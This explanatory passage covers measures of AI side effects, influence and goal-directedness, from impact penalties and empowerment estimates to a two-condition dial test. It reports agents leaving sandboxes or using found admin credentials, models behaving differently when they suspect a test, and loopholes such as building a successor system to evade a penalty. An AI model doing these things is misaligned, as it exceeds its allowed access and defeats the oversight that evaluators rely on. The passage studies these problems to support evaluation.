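The method depends on the model using its full ability when it measures a single block. If it underperformed there too, the method would underestimate what it can achieve, and the model could look fully goal-directed, with a score of 1. Such a score isn't always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that it is good to make money but not by fraud, and that many threat models assume a system willing to use any means available.

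### Measuring what a system changes

None of these scores measures what else a system changed while it worked. Research on side effects tries to measure that. A robot told to fetch a box may knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid the vase. Designers can't list everything that should stay as it is, so some researchers have looked for a general penalty for changing the environment.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, Shane Legg and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which counts the states of the world that a system can no longer reach:

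penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s))

R(x, s) measures how easily the system could get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the system is already in s, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if getting there takes time. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the system had done nothing.

Turner, whose theorem about shutdown came up earlier, proposed attainable utility preservation with colleagues in 2019. It uses a set of extra goals, which can be quite arbitrary:

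penalty = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ(action) is the most reward the system could expect if it took the action now and pursued goal i from then on. With either measure, the designer scales the penalty and subtracts it from the system's reward.

Suppose a system turns the dial to 8 and then welds it in place. It could reach all eight settings before, but now it can reach only one, so relative reachability gives a penalty of about 7/8. Attainable utility preservation gives the same result if the extra goals are the eight settings, because seven of them have become impossible.

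If the system turns the dial without welding it, both penalties are close to zero, since the system can turn it back. Both measures would therefore penalize S only slightly, although S determines the setting every day. If setting 8 flooded a village, the penalties would reflect the flood only if the list of states or goals included the village.

The measures give different results when a system gains options. Suppose the dial is stuck at 3 and the system frees it. Relative reachability counts only losses, so its penalty is zero. Attainable utility preservation counts changes in either direction, so its penalty is 7/8. Penalizing gains would discourage a useful repair, but it would also discourage a system from gathering power, which relative reachability would allow.

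Both results depend on what "doing nothing" means. Researchers have tried three baselines, and each has a known failure:

- The starting state. The penalty compares the world with how it was at the beginning. But the machine changes by itself, so a system that wanted to avoid the penalty would have a reason to hold it still. In a standard example, a robot stops a customer from eating sushi because nobody can undo eating it.
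- Inaction from the start. The penalty compares the world with what it would be like if the system had never acted. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Once it has the reward, it has a reason to put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it.
- Inaction for one step. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot now leaves the rescued vase alone. But if it has opened a door and the wind is about to blow the vase over, it has no reason to close the door, because doing nothing at that moment would leave the door open.

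Doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, as it would be for a system driving a car around a bend. Armstrong describes another loophole, in which a system builds a second system to act for it. If the first system limits its own abilities enough, the measure may show little change while the second acts without restriction.

Researchers developed both measures in small grid worlds, where a program can compute every reachable state. Turner and colleagues later used theirs in a larger game, with one extra goal, chosen at random. A language model with access to a company's computers can reach far more states than anyone could list. It's also unclear what doing nothing would mean there, since a manager might give an idle agent's job to another agent.

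### The influence of language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do not need to list states. They measure how much information an agent's actual actions carry about what happens later, and omit the maximum in the usual definition of empowerment. They record an agent's text interactions and train a program to recognize which later observation belongs to a given moment, once with the agent's action given and once without it. The estimate, in bits, is how much knowing the action helps.

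Song and colleagues checked the method on two puzzles for which they could calculate the right answers, and its estimates ranked situations in nearly the same order as those answers. Agents with more influence also tended to earn more reward. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, influence fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.

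On simulated websites, influence and reward rose together on three of four sites. The exceptions are more informative for separating the two:

| What happened | Influence | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| A shopping task depended on reasoning about prices | High | Unrelated to influence |
| Qwen left the simulated Reddit for the real internet in 40% of runs | Fairly high | Low |
| Small models invented invalid commands in a customer-service test and got many different error messages | Higher than for a larger model | Very low |

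Qwen's failure at its task would look unremarkable in a table of success rates, but in the same runs the agent went outside its test environment. The invalid commands, by contrast, raised the influence score without giving the models any useful control.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could identify important moments. They changed a shopping site so that an agent had to find an administrator's login details on a hidden page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, but the method only approximates it. Logging in earned no reward, so an ordinary benchmark would not have marked it as important.

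However, S would score zero on this measure, as it would on the earlier measure of information from actual actions, even though the machine would behave quite differently without S. A measure of intervention has to compare what happens when the system is present with what happens when it is absent.

### With and without the dial

On the toy machine, the owner can make that comparison. The owner runs each forecaster for many days with the dial disconnected and for many days with it connected, and records two numbers each time. One is log loss. The other is the shift in the settings,

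shift = Σ P(s) × log₂ [P(s) ÷ P₀(s)], summed over the eight settings

where P(s) is how often the machine ends in setting s with the system present, and P₀(s) is how often it does so by default, which is one day in eight. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. If the machine always ends in setting 8, the shift is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

Let G be a forecaster that reads the gauge as well as F does, but whenever the dial works, G turns it to 8 and forecasts 8 with certainty. Suppose also that S announces "8" with certainty every day.

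| | Loss, dial disconnected | Shift, dial disconnected | Loss, dial connected | Shift, dial connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| G | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| S | Infinite | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A forecaster with no information | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

F and G look identical with the dial disconnected, and G and S look identical with it connected, so both conditions are needed to tell the three apart. G understands the machine and controls it, F only understands it, and S only controls it. The loss with the dial disconnected measures knowledge, because no forecaster can lower it by controlling the machine, and the shift with the dial connected measures intervention.

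A forecaster whose loss drops suddenly when it gains control of something is probably using that control. The owner could notice the drop even without a good record of the settings.

It can also reveal a system that the shift does not detect. Suppose a forecaster turns the dial to a random setting every morning and announces that setting. Its loss is 0, and its shift is also 0 because each setting still comes up one day in eight. With the dial connected, it looks like a perfect and harmless forecaster, but its loss would rise as soon as the owner disconnected the dial.

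The owner could also catch it by calculating the shift separately for each gauge reading. By default, a reading makes one setting 90% likely, whereas this forecaster makes all eight equally likely, a shift of about 2.4 bits. Calculated the same way, G's shift rises from 3 bits to about 5.4, so shifts are comparable only if they use the same baseline.

The test needs a fair number of days because the settings of an untouched machine will not come up exactly equally often. Over 100 days, chance alone produces a measured shift of about 0.05 bits on average, so F's result would be near that rather than zero.

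Something similar should work for a language-model agent in a sandbox, a closed copy of a computer system. An evaluator could ask the agent the same questions with tools that can only read files and with tools that can also change them, then compare the sandbox with identical copies in which no agent ran. The default would be harder to establish than for the machine, because software updates and other users also change the sandbox, but she could run many copies without the agent to see how much they vary.

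### Readers, suspicion and hidden ability

The two-condition test counts only what a system does with the dial. Suppose the owner is afraid of setting 8 and turns the dial to 1 whenever F's top guess is 8. F's guesses then reduce the share of days on which the machine ends in setting 8 from 12.5% to 1.25%, a shift of about 0.19 bits, even though F doesn't touch anything.

F's forecasts also appear to get worse. On one day in eight, F gives 90% to setting 8, but the machine ends in setting 1 because the owner acted on the warning. F's average loss rises from 0.75 bits to about 1.4, even though its warnings have become more useful. To measure this influence, the owner could read the forecasts only on randomly chosen days and compare those days with the rest. That is harder for a public forecast about a national election, because the election happens only once and the forecast has millions of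 readers. Empowerment estimates also miss this kind of influence. Song and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't capture indirect influence on what others believe and decide.

A system may also behave differently when it believes it is being tested. G might leave the dial alone whenever the conditions look artificial, and so get the same results as F. Late in the training of OpenAI's o3, for example, whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Making a test more realistic reduces this problem, but it can also mean that turning the dial causes actual harm.

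A short test can miss rare behavior even if the system doesn't detect that it is being tested. A system with a 1% chance of turning the dial each day has a 37% chance of never turning it during a 100-day test.

F's zero shift shows only that F didn't use the dial. To find out whether it could, the owner would have to ask it to produce setting 3 on one day and setting 6 on another. S would fail because it always produces 8. If F failed too, it might lack the ability, or the request might have been unclear, or F might not have had suitable tools. Warrier and colleagues found that models' scores depended on the wording of the prompt, and Song and colleagues saw influence nearly disappear when they left out one instruction about reasoning.

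A poor result therefore sets only a lower limit on what a system can do. Evaluators can raise that limit by training the system on the task, as Schmied and colleagues did with the buttons, but a better method may later raise it again.
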